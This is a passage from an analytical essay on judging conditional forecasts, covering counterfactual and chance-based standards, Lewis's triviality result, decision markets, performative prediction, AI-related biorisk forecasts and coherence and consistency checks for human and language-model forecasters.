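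A forecast that depends on a policy is hard to judge when the policy could have taken different forms. Given the condition "if there had been an arms treaty by 2035", one person might imagine the treaty that the great powers came closest to signing, which was probably weak. Another might imagine the strict treaty that campaigners wanted. Adding detail to a condition can reverse the answer. For example, a match would have lit if it had been struck, but not if it had been struck in a room without oxygen.

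Chancy outcomes cause a separate problem for the account. If a coin was never spun, it lands heads in some of the worlds most like ours where it is spun, and tails in others. On Lewis's theory, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are therefore both false. On Stalnaker's, it is undetermined which is true. Neither result gives us a reason to reward a forecaster for saying 50%.

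Objective chance is a more natural standard for a forecast stated as a number. If a coin is fair, 50% was the correct forecast whether or not anybody spun it, and 70% was wrong by 20 points. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) similarly defines a conditional forecast as correct if it equals the outcome's probability under the true causal mechanism. The forecast is "observationally correct" if this holds for every condition that could occur once the forecast is known, and "counterfactually correct" if it holds for the conditions that could not.

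Boeken and colleagues give the example of a policy maker who introduces social distancing if the forecasts favour it. In a simplified model, distancing always leads to few Covid cases and its absence always leads to many. A forecaster who predicts this ensures that the policy maker chooses distancing. The forecast for no distancing can then never be tested against an outcome, but it is still correct, because in the model no distancing would lead to many cases. Boeken and colleagues have to use an intervention to define correctness for this forecast, because the ordinary definition of P(Y|X) gives no value when X has probability zero.

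The chance standard scores forecasts of 70% and 10% differently, and it doesn't require a verdict on what would have happened. However, somebody has to know the mechanism that produces the outcome. That is easy for a fair coin, and in computer simulations such as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), researchers can fork the simulated world and see what an intervention does. Nobody has a model of that quality for AI and international politics.

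Chances also change with time. Suppose a traveller misses a flight that later crashes because of a rare fault. At the moment the traveller missed it, the chance of dying on that flight was perhaps one in several million. After the crash, almost everybody would say "if you had caught it, you would be dead." A judge could reasonably use either the chance at the time or what is known after the crash, but a forecaster who had said the flight was safe would score well on the first standard and badly on the second.

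### Lewis's triviality result

Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, P(U|c) can't be the probability that a statement "if c, then U" is true. A judge therefore can't score the forecast as they would an ordinary one, by finding out whether that statement is true.

The rain example from earlier is enough to show why. The chance of rain tomorrow was 40% overall and 70% if it rained today. Suppose some statement S, meaning "if it rains today, it rains tomorrow", always has the same probability as the conditional forecast, including after the forecaster learns something new. If the forecaster learned that tomorrow would be wet, their conditional forecast would rise to 100%, so S would have probability 1. If they learned that tomorrow would be dry, both would fall to 0. Before learning either, the forecaster must therefore give S the average of these, weighted by the chance of each:

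P(S) = 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4

But S was supposed to have a probability of 0.7. The two numbers can be equal only if rain today doesn't change the probability of rain tomorrow, in which case there was no reason to ask a conditional question.

One can resist the proof by denying that conditionals have truth values, as Adams did, by letting the meaning of the conditional shift as the forecaster learns, or by accepting that the conditional is true or false but denying that its probability equals P(U|c). In *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, Sikorski (2022) discusses popular ways of blocking the proof. He also argues that the experimental evidence for equating the probability of a conditional with the conditional probability is weaker than people often suppose. This gives question writers a reason to avoid asking "how likely is it that if c, then U?",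 since forecasters may not all answer with P(U|c).

The result matters for judging forecasts because even an all-knowing judge could mark an honest forecaster wrong. In the lab example, an oracle could see what would have happened if each of the 800 labs that didn't pause had paused, with its test results unchanged. Accidents would have followed at 12 of the 40 labs with alarming results and 38 of the 760 with reassuring ones, which is 50 in 800, or 6.25%. A forecaster who said 25% would look far too pessimistic, because the oracle would be checking the forecast against the labs that had least reason to pause. Yet 25% was exactly right as an observational forecast, and 25% of the labs that did pause had accidents.

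### What the question has to specify

A question writer can prevent much of this ambiguity by saying how the condition comes about. If the condition is "if the lab pauses for any reason", forecasters should give the observational probability. If it is "if a regulator orders the lab to pause on 1 March, whatever its tests show", they should give the interventional one. A good rationale for the first forecast should discuss why labs pause, but those reasons shouldn't change the number in the second. If a condition can come about in very different ways, as "no aligned AGI" can, the writer should split it up or specify which way they mean.

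If judges will assess the forecast after the condition fails, the writer of the question should also specify when the imagined history departs from the real one, which facts stay the same, and whether judges may use later discoveries. For example, an inquiry in 2036 might reveal that a treaty rejected in 2035 contained a fatal loophole. The loophole affects what the treaty would have done, but a forecaster who couldn't have known about it in 2030 shouldn't be faulted for missing it. The writer should also specify whether judges are to estimate the true chance or assess how well the forecast was supported by the evidence available when it was made.

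Someone could still ask forecasters which reading they had in mind for questions that are already open, such as those in the study by McCaslin and colleagues. It would be best to ask before the conditions fail, because afterwards each forecaster can choose the reading that makes their forecast look best.

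## What do the branches that occur tell us about those that do not?

The simplest remedy for missing scores is to score the forecasts whose conditions occurred and trust the forecaster on the rest, which works only if skill on one branch carries over to the other. That is somewhat plausible, since people who forecast well on one subject often do well on others, but a set of forecasts about the 2020 US presidential election shows how hard it is to check.

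### Five forecasts about an election

In early 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of five US indicators from the forecasting company Hypermind. Between August and November that year, forecasters gave probabilities for each indicator's value at the end of 2022 and of 2024, once assuming that Donald Trump won the 2020 election and once assuming that he didn't. Trump lost, which annulled the half of the forecasts that assumed he won.

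*Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, by an Open Philanthropy employee, checks the half of the forecasts whose conditions occurred against the 2022 figures. It covers only Hypermind's combined forecast on the final day, so it shows how the group did but not how any individual forecaster did. It uses a log score on which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all the permitted values gets zero.

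| Indicator, end of 2022 | Log score | Forecast and result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | 2.88 | No clear bias |
| GDP | 1.44 | Somewhat too low |
| Rank in the World Happiness Report | −1.05 | Expected 17th to 20th, came 15th |
| Share of prime-age adults in work | −2.38 | About 4 percentage points too low |
| Covid deaths | Minus infinity | Expected 100,000 to 300,000, against 750,000 |

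The Covid forecast got the worst possible score because the group gave the true value zero probability. Other forecasters at the time made much the same mistake, largely missing the waves that new variants caused.

The forecasts for the two branches differed little. On average, the group expected the US to rank 19.9 for happiness if Trump won and 18.4 if he didn't, a gap of 1.5 places. The true rank was 3.4 places away from the forecast whose condition occurred, so the error was more than twice the gap. For Covid deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap. The author concludes that when a method's usual error is larger than the difference it finds between two branches, we should be slower to believe in the difference.

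That is sensible advice, but it depends on the errors in the two branches being fairly independent. New variants would presumably have arrived under either president, and if both Covid forecasts were 500,000 deaths too low, the gap between them could still be exactly right. If the errors in the two branches have the same typical size σ and a correlation of ρ, the error in the gap has a typical size of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. If we treat the 2022 errors as typical, the gap in happiness rank is larger than its typical error only if ρ is above 0.90. For Covid deaths, ρ must be above 0.997. A correlation above 0.90 is plausible and one above 0.997 is much less so, but nobody can measure the correlation because we see only one outcome of each election.

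The good scores are just as hard to apply to the branch that did not occur. The author guesses that GDP and the S&P 500 were easier because forecasters could extend a trend or copy the financial markets. If so, the scores reflect a skill that would have been useful under either president. A forecaster who ignored the election could have scored as well, so the scores don't show that anybody understood what difference the president would make.

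The author also wonders whether these were the right indicators, since economic growth may not depend much on who is president. Paired forecasts on Metaculus sometimes differ much more. When the author wrote, its forecasters gave a 37% chance that the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if high-level machine intelligence arrived by 2040, and 22% if it didn't. A gap of 15 points is easier to take seriously than one of 1.5 places, though only one of the two conditions will occur, so we will never see the outcome under the other.

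### A perfect record on one side

Suppose two engineers forecast floods in 100 towns, each below a dam. Both say that each town has a 10% chance of flooding if its dam's gates stay shut. For open gates, one says 15% and the other says 95%. All the gates stay shut, and ten towns flood. Both engineers are perfectly calibrated and have the same score, because their forecasts for open gates are never scored. If the true risk with open gates is 20%, the first engineer is off by 5 percentage points and the second by 75, but watching another thousand towns with closed gates would not show which engineer is closer.

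The record is more useful if we know how the forecasts were made. Suppose an engineer calculated both from one model of the valley, changing only the flow at the dam. Ten floods in 100 towns then support the parts of the model that both calculations use, such as the rainfall and the height of the river banks, but they don't test the flow through an open gate. We can reasonably trust the second forecast if somebody has measured that flow at similar dams, but if the engineer guessed it, the good record doesn't support the guess.

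Inference across branches is also reasonable when the scored forecasts are a fair sample of all the forecasts, as they would be if an organiser chose at random which ones to score. In the real world, however, unlikely and dramatic conditions fail most often, so most of the scored forecasts are about what happens when nothing much changes.

Suppose a forecaster makes 50 conditional pairs, and each condition has a 10% chance of occurring. On average, 45 of the scores will come from branches where nothing changed and 5 from branches where something did. If the forecaster's average Brier penalty, on the 0-to-1 scale, is 0.10 when nothing changes and 0.40 when something does, the overall average is a respectable 0.13. Yet on the five forecasts that people probably cared about most, the forecaster did worse than someone who always says 50%, whose penalty is always 0.25. An organiser should at least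 keep separate records for the two kinds of branch, although five scores are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The same limits will apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, which ran in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The median expert also gives a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If progress turns out to be rapid, the $70 billion forecast can be checked against the FBI's figures in a few years. Success would show that the experts understood online crime in a world of fast progress. But nobody could test the $46 billion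 forecast, or the $24 billion difference that the experts attribute to the pace of AI. Testing the 10% forecast would have to wait until 2100, and skill at predicting fraud may have little to do with skill at predicting such a catastrophe.

### Why forecasters neglect the unlikely branch

The incentive to be accurate shrinks in proportion to the condition's chance of occurring, so a branch with a 0.5% chance has only one two-hundredth of the usual incentive. The boldest conditional forecast in FRI's study of conditional trees was on such a branch.

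Suppose a day's research would improve a forecast enough to earn an extra $100 if the organiser scores it. That day is worth 50 cents on average if spent on the branch with a 0.5% chance of occurring, and $99.50 if spent on the other branch. A forecaster with one day who works for the score will spend all of it on the likelier branch. This makes it harder to trust the forecaster on branches that don't occur, because the good record comes from the branches that got the effort. Many forecasters are conscientious and will think hard about both branches anyway, but we can't tell that from their scores.

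An organiser can restore the incentive by paying 200 times as much when the condition occurs, so that the $100 becomes $20,000. This requires a large reserve of money and a fairly accurate estimate of the condition's probability. An organiser who wrongly put the probability at 1% would multiply the prize by only 100, restoring half of the incentive. The larger prize gives forecasters a reason to work on the unlikely branch beforehand, but if the condition doesn't occur, the organiser still learns nothing about how well they forecast that branch.

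### When the forecast affects the choice

So far we have assumed that the forecaster has no influence over the condition. When a decision maker reads the forecasts before choosing, the forecaster can lose money by reporting honestly.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the higher chance of finishing on time, according to a pair of conditional markets. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the figure for B but believes A's should be 70%. The markets pay people for improving on the previous forecast, so the expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer.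 The manager then pays the expert for correcting A's forecast and voids the market on B, where the expert lied.

Chen and colleagues start from the partly random choice described earlier, and divide each score by the chance that its option had. The division cancels the expert's influence over the decision. If option a has probability d(a) of selection, and s(a) is the score that the expert expects on that option, then the expert's total expected score is the sum over all options of

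d(a) × s(a) / d(a) = s(a)

The chance of selection has dropped out, so the expert gains nothing by changing it.

Suppose the manager hires the market's favourite with 90% probability and the other developer with 10%, and pays according to the 0-to-1 Brier score. If the manager hires A, moving A's forecast from 60% to the true 70% earns 0.1², or 0.01, on average. An honest expert has a 10% chance of that payment, multiplied by ten, and so expects 0.01. An expert who falsely marks B down by 15 points, to 65%, makes A the favourite but still expects 0.01 from A, because the higher chance of payment comes with a smaller multiplier. However, the manager now has a 10% chance of hiring B, in which case the lie costs the expert an average of ten times 0.15², or 0.225. This reduces the expert's expected earnings by 0.0225, leaving an expected loss of 0.0125 overall.

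The lottery is unavoidable. If two experts agree about everything except an option that has no chance of selection, both expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a strict reason to report their own view of that option. The same argument applies to any forecast whose condition is certain to fail.

A smaller lottery also raises the most that the organiser could have to pay. An option with a 1% chance needs its score multiplied by 100, and one with a 0.1% chance by 1,000, so the maximum payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The result also assumes that experts don't mind risk and don't care which option wins. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI policy, where many of the best-informed forecasters work for the companies concerned or campaign against them.

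### A false forecast that nobody can score

In a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Boeken and colleagues studied the same problem without assuming that the scorer knows how forecasts affect the condition. In one of their examples, adapted from earlier work on decision markets, a decision maker picks whichever of two projects, A or B, has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for A and 25% for B. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks A, and the forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25, because a fifty-fifty event is the hardest kind to forecast. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the decision maker picks B and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

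Anyone who judged this forecaster by the record on the realised branch would trust them, because the 25% forecast for project B was exactly right. But the 20% forecast for project A was a lie that led the decision maker to reject the better project, and it was never scored because project A was not carried out. The lower penalty is a sufficient motive for the lie, even if the forecaster doesn't prefer either project.

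Even the scored forecast may be false. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a variant with a different decision rule, in which the forecaster does better by reporting 40% for both actions. The decision maker then takes the action that is easier to forecast, and the expected penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for honest reporting. A perfect forecast of the easier action would have a lower penalty than either.

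Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If forecasts can influence the condition in ways the scorer doesn't know, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty, because some events are easier to forecast than others and forecasters gain by steering towards them. Giving every branch some chance helps only if the scorer also divides each score by the chance of its branch, as Chen and colleagues do. The scorer must therefore know those chances or estimate them without bias, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can make such an estimate.

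They offer two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make a worse action attractive, so the scorer needs to know a lower bound on the gap in value between the actions. In the example, success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the projects differ in expected value by 0.25, and a bonus of up to 0.2 is safe. An honest forecaster expects 0.65 in total, 0.5 from project A and 0.15 from the bonus, while the liar expects only about 0.41. This protects the decision maker, who now gets project A. It helps much less in judging the forecast for project B, because any figure below 50% leads to the same choice and the same payment.

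The other remedy is to stop penalizing forecasters for unavoidable uncertainty. A forecaster who reports x for an event with true probability p expects a Brier penalty of (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The scorer estimates the second term and subtracts it, which leaves only the forecaster's own error. Easy events then have no advantage over hard ones, so forecasters no longer have a reason to lie about project A. But they still have no reason to tell the truth about it, because an honest forecaster and a liar would both expect a penalty of zero. The scorer also needs at least two observations of each branch that occurs to estimate p. This is feasible for traffic on a road, which can be observed every day, but not for an arms treaty, which supplies only one observation.

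### Why governments can't draw lots

A government that wanted honest forecasts about both signing a treaty and refusing one would have to choose by lottery and abide by the result. If forecasters suspect that officials would ignore a draw in favour of the worse option, they will assume that option has no chance of being chosen and will have no incentive to forecast its effects honestly. Their suspicion would be reasonable, because it is hard to imagine a minister explaining that the government used a lottery to decide whether to license a model that forecasters thought dangerous. Some losses could also be permanent, and a country can't repeat the decision often enough for good and bad draws to average out.

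Lotteries are more acceptable where the stakes are small and the choice is easy to reverse. A regulator could draw lots to decide which labs to inspect first, or a company could use them to choose which applicants get early access to a new system. But many conditions in AI risk forecasts, such as AI killing a million people by accident, are not choices that an official makes, so they cannot be assigned by lottery.

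### A condition that was met early

Sometimes a branch that forecasters thought unlikely occurs. For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, according to FRI's summary of the results, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI then asked how thirteen possible advances in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would change that figure. The median expert forecast rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments with viruses.

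Most participants expected AI to match a group of top virologists on the test only after 2030. But when FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them in April 2025. By the following winter, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outperforming human experts on the test, according to a review by the security organisation NTI.

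So the 1.5% forecast probably applies, although FRI has described its condition in two ways. FRI's summary refers to results that AI achieves in the first quarter of 2026. Its blog post about the same study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, refers to an evaluation performed in that quarter. A strict judge might say that AI met the condition a year too early, while a lenient one would ask only whether AI had the ability by that quarter.

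The participants were badly wrong about when AI would reach this level, but that error was in forecasting the condition and doesn't tell us whether they were right about what would follow. They might have pictured a model that was much more useful in a laboratory than o3 was. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that AI models quickly reach top scores on published tests like this one, and that it is hard to know what those scores imply about real danger.

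A laboratory experiment gives some evidence about the link between test results and practical help. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the lab, whereas FRI's earlier participants had underestimated how well it would do on a written test. This is weak evidence that the 1.5% forecast was too high, since that forecast presumably relied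 partly on inferring practical help from test results. Newer models may help more.

Parry and colleagues also checked whether the people who forecast the experiment well had different views about epidemics. The 15 respondents who did best on twelve questions with known answers had given a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, against 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of the 15 ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than seventy, while the whole group's range was 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. People with similarly good records on laboratory novices therefore still disagreed widely about epidemics.

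What happens in 2028 will reveal little about which figure is right. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would, after a year without one, give the higher figure a 49.7% chance. The lower forecast would get the better Brier score, but that would happen 98.5% of the time even if the true risk were 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 consecutive epidemic-free years to reach odds of ten to one in favour of the lower figure.

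A quiet year would be even less informative if governments acted on the study. The median expert gave a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Testing the 1.25% forecast would require going without those protections for many years.

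An epidemic in 2028 would be much stronger evidence, shifting even odds between 1.5% and 0.3% to five to one in favour of 1.5%. But investigators would first have to establish that people had caused it, which is still disputed for Covid.

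## What can coherence with unconditional forecasts catch?

Even when a condition never occurs, a forecaster's numbers have to agree with one another. A judge can check this on the day the forecaster gives them.

If U happens, it happens either with c or without it. The chance that c and U both happen is P(c) times P(U|c), and the chance that U happens without c is P(not c) times P(U|not c). Adding the two gives the overall chance of U:

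P(U) = P(U|c)P(c) + P(U|not c)P(not c)

In the rain example, suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain today, and for tomorrow gives 70% if it rains today and 20% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, their overall forecast for tomorrow has to be 40%. If they say 60% instead, their forecasts are incoherent, and at least one of the four numbers has to change.

A bookmaker who traded at those incoherent prices would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the bookmaker money whatever the weather. A customer could sell the bookmaker a €1 bet on rain tomorrow for 60 cents, then cover it by buying two €1 bets on rain tomorrow, one for 70 cents that applies only if today is wet and one for 20 cents that applies only if today is dry. The bookmaker refunds whichever doesn't apply, so the customer is 10 cents down if today is wet and 40 cents up if it is dry. If the customer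 also pays 20 cents for a bet that returns 50 cents if today is wet, they make 20 cents either way.

### Checking three numbers instead of four

McCaslin and colleagues could apply only part of this test, because their respondents didn't state P(U|not c). It has to be worked out from the other three numbers:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(U|c)P(c)) / P(not c)

Since this formula makes the total come out right whatever the respondent said, a mistake shows only if the result is an impossible probability. The result is negative if P(U|c)P(c) is greater than P(U), which would mean that c and U are likelier to happen together than U is to happen at all. (It can also exceed 100%, but hardly ever for people who put extinction near 0.25%.)

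The survey software therefore checked that P(U) was greater than P(U|c)P(c), and asked respondents to revise their answers if it wasn't. It asked only once per question, and the researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still inconsistent at the end. Suppose somebody puts extinction at 0.1% overall, the condition at 5%, and extinction at 10% if the condition occurs. These answers fail the check because 5% of 10% is 0.5%, which is more than the 0.1% they gave for extinction overall. According to McCaslin and colleagues, respondents often made this mistake at first. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy, and it is easy to make when the condition brings a vivid story to mind.

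So the check finds real slips, but it also lets many forecasts pass, as the rain example shows. If a forecaster gives 40% for rain today and 40% for rain tomorrow, any P(U|c) from 0 to 100% passes, because even at 100% the probability of rain on both days is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is no more than the probability of rain tomorrow. If the forecaster also gives 20% for rain tomorrow given a dry day today, only 70% passes.

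### Room for almost any number

On the condition about AI shutting people out, the study's boldest respondent gave 0.1% for P(U), 0.5% for P(c) and 10% for P(U|c). Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, which is half of P(U), so the answer passes the coherence check.

But any other P(U|c) from 0 to 20% would also have passed. At 20%, the condition would account for the entire 0.1% probability of extinction. Respondents could therefore have passed whether they thought the condition ruled out extinction or made it 200 times as likely. This is a very loose check on an answer that by itself gave the question most of its high crux score.

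The highest coherent P(U|c) is P(U) divided by P(c). This limit is fairly tight for likely conditions. Someone who puts extinction at 0.25% and gives an AI a 43% chance of passing the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet can't put extinction above 0.58% if the AI passes. The limit is much looser for people who are more worried about AI. The experts' average figures of 16.8% for extinction and 17% for rapid growth in deep learning revenue allow anything up to 99%. If a forecaster thinks the condition is no more likely than extinction, there is no limit.

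Asking for P(U|not c) as well would help only if people can state very small probabilities precisely. Any error in that number is multiplied by P(not c)/P(c) in the implied P(U|c). This factor is 1.5 in the rain example and 199 for the bold respondent. If this respondent had put extinction at 0.05% if the condition failed, and both that figure and the overall 0.1% were accurate to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, P(U|c) would have to lie between about 8% and 12%. If they had given the rounder figure of 0.1% instead, P(U|c) would have to be about 0.1%. Few people have opinions about human extinction precise enough to distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%. They might find "half as likely" easier to judge than "0.05%", and *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* notes earlier evidence in favour of deriving probabilities from relative judgments.

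Even knowing the true P(U) would not help much. In the flood example, both engineers gave a 10% chance of a flood with the gates shut, but with the gates open one gave 15% and the other 95%. If there is a 1% chance that the gates open, their overall forecasts should be 10.05% and 10.85%. A judge would need many towns to tell those apart. The test most tightly constrains the more likely branch of a pair, which will probably be scored anyway.

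A mismatch between the four numbers isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, either. The law applies to observational forecasts, and interventional forecasts can be correct without satisfying it. In the example of the 1,000 labs, 20% of the labs pause and 15% have accidents. The correct interventional forecasts were 10% if a regulator orders every lab to pause and 20% if the regulator forbids pausing. Weighting these by the shares of labs that do and don't pause gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%, not 15%. A judge who didn't ask which kind of forecast the forecaster meant would mark two correct answers as incoherent.

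### Sixteen scenarios

Asking about several conditions together makes the test more demanding. In the follow-up survey, seven superforecasters considered all sixteen yes-or-no combinations of four conditions: AI shutting people out, extinction-level pathogens, mass deaths caused by AI, and an AI system that developers shut down for seeking power. They gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. McCaslin and colleagues made sure that each person's probabilities for the sixteen combinations added up to 100%, and showed each person the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied. Respondents could also see and revise their earlier answers.

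A judge can also compare the scenario probabilities with the P(c) that the person gave earlier. Each condition occurs in eight of the sixteen scenarios, so those eight probabilities should add up to P(c). If the person had put a condition at 0.5%, its eight scenarios would have to average about 0.06%. Entering 1% for each, which looks suitably small on a form, would raise the condition's probability to 8%.

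The superforecasters' combined answers put the probability of extinction at 10.7 times their starting estimate if all four conditions occurred, and at 0.3 times if none did. The starting estimate was the 0.94% mentioned earlier, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Of the two people who had raised their estimates, one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events between the two surveys, or working through the scenarios, may have changed these people's minds.

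If the exercise caused the increase, the earlier figures of 0.1% and 1% may have left out risks that these two people recognised as soon as they had to list them. But a long list can also push the total up, because people are reluctant to enter 0.001% for an item. Checking for coherence can't show which happened, since 1% and 4.2% can each belong to a coherent set of answers. Asking everyone for their overall probability again just before the exercise would have separated the effect of the exercise from that of the news.

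Part of the increase seems to come from how the researchers combined the answers. Eight people averaging 0.25% have a total of about 2 percentage points. The two revisions bring that to about 5.5 points, so the seven who took part in the follow-up can have averaged at most about 0.8%, well below 0.94%. One person's 4.2% makes up about three quarters of the 5.5 points. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the probabilities of extinction separately and then multiplied the averages, which can give a total higher than the average of the individual totals.

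### Averaging coherent forecasts

Suppose two forecasters both put extinction at 0.1% overall. The first gives the condition a 0.5% chance and puts extinction at 10% if the condition occurs. The second gives the condition a 30% chance and thinks it makes no difference, so extinction stays at 0.1%. Both are coherent, because multiplying the chance of the condition by the chance of extinction given the condition yields 0.05% for the first and 0.03% for the second, both below 0.1%.

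Their average P(c) is 15.25% and their average P(U|c) is 5.05%. Multiplying these gives 0.77%, nearly eight times the 0.1% overall risk that both accept. For the total to be 0.1%, the probability of extinction if the condition failed would have to be negative.

The averages fail because they combine one person's high P(U|c) with the other person's high P(c), a combination that neither believes. The averages in the real survey have the same problem. An event with a probability of 16% can multiply the probability of another by at most 6.25, since 16% times 6.25 is 100%. Yet the superforecasters gave the condition about AI shutting people out an average probability of 16% and an average multiplier of 13.4. For mass deaths with an ineffectual response, the average multiplier was 23 and the limit was about 17. A tree built from these averages is impossible, even though the researchers had asked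 every respondent to correct any incoherent answers.

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that simple averaging works only if every expert is coherent and answers every question. With conditional forecasts, it can fail even then. One remedy is to average the forecasters' probabilities that c and U both happen, then divide by their average P(c). For the two forecasters above, this gives 0.04% / 15.25%, or about 0.26%.

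That figure is coherent but not obviously better. It gives the second forecaster sixty times as much weight on this branch because they thought the condition was sixty times as likely. This is partly reasonable, because if the condition occurs, that will count in favour of whoever expected it. But it gives almost no weight to the warning from the first forecaster, who may have thought much harder about what the condition would mean. Anyone judging reasoning about an unlikely branch should look at the individual answers before combining them.

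### Coherence and accuracy in people

Coherence would be more useful for judging forecasts whose conditions never occur if coherent forecasters also tended to be accurate. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) builds on that idea by giving more weight in the group's forecast to people whose related forecasts conflict less. An organiser can do this without knowing anyone's track record, which is a great advantage when most forecasts will never be scored.

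*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* gives evidence for the approach, using nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Adjusting the estimates to make them coherent produced significantly more accurate forecasts when people who seemed more credible got more weight than when everyone was weighted equally.

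Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) distinguish two reasons why weighting people's answers by coherence can work. In some tasks, such as a textbook problem in Bayesian reasoning, the right answer depends on following the laws of probability, so an incoherent answer must be wrong. In other tasks, coherence is only a clue that the person knows the subject. They find support for both reasons, but coherence weighting sometimes makes the group less accurate, especially when the weighting is most extreme.

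Forecasts about AI and extinction are mainly the second kind of task, where coherence is only a clue and is easy to fake. In the survey, three of the other seven superforecasters said that AI shutting people out wouldn't change their probability of extinction at all. Anyone who gives the same number for P(U), P(U|c) and P(U|not c) is coherent whatever P(c) is. A forecaster may do this after carefully judging that the condition doesn't matter, or just to finish the form quickly, and weighting forecasts by coherence would reward both equally.

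### Consistency checks for language models

The most detailed evidence comes from AI forecasters, because researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions without fatigue affecting its answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3.1 in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took questions with known answers from forecasting platforms and news articles, and used them to build sets of related questions. They then asked a model each question separately and applied ten checks, three of which involve conditional forecasts.

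They measured inconsistency in two ways. One is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. The other is how far the forecasts differ from what a coherent forecaster would produce by running a limited number of random simulations. The table shows how strongly inconsistency on each check correlated with the models' Brier scores, as a range across the two measures. A correlation near 1 means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

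| Check | What should match | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The chance of c, times the chance of U given c, and the chance of both | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Chain | The same for three events in a row | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Total probability | The overall chance of U, and the weighted average of the pair | 0.20 to 0.77 | −0.11 to 0.06 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

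The conjunction check did very well. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, correlated at only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets. The total-probability check, given by the equation at the start of this section, was unreliable on the platform questions and useless on the news questions.

A likely reason is that a forecaster can pass the total-probability check without effort. Paleka and colleagues note that a model which answers 50% to everything passes it. That model fails the conjunction check, because it gives 50% for two events together although its other answers imply 25%. To pass both checks, a forecaster has to judge how much less likely two events are together than either is alone. The organiser of a survey like FRI's could apply the conjunction check by asking forecasters, preferably on a different day, for the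 probability that c and U both happen, and comparing the answer with P(c) times P(U|c).

Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and part of these correlations arises because better models are better at both tasks. The Brier scores also came from unconditional questions, so the results suggest that a model which handles conditional probabilities consistently will tend to be good at unconditional forecasting. They don't show that its conditional forecasts are accurate. The results also compare one model with another, so a judge can't use them to decide which of a single forecaster's fifty conditional forecasts to trust.

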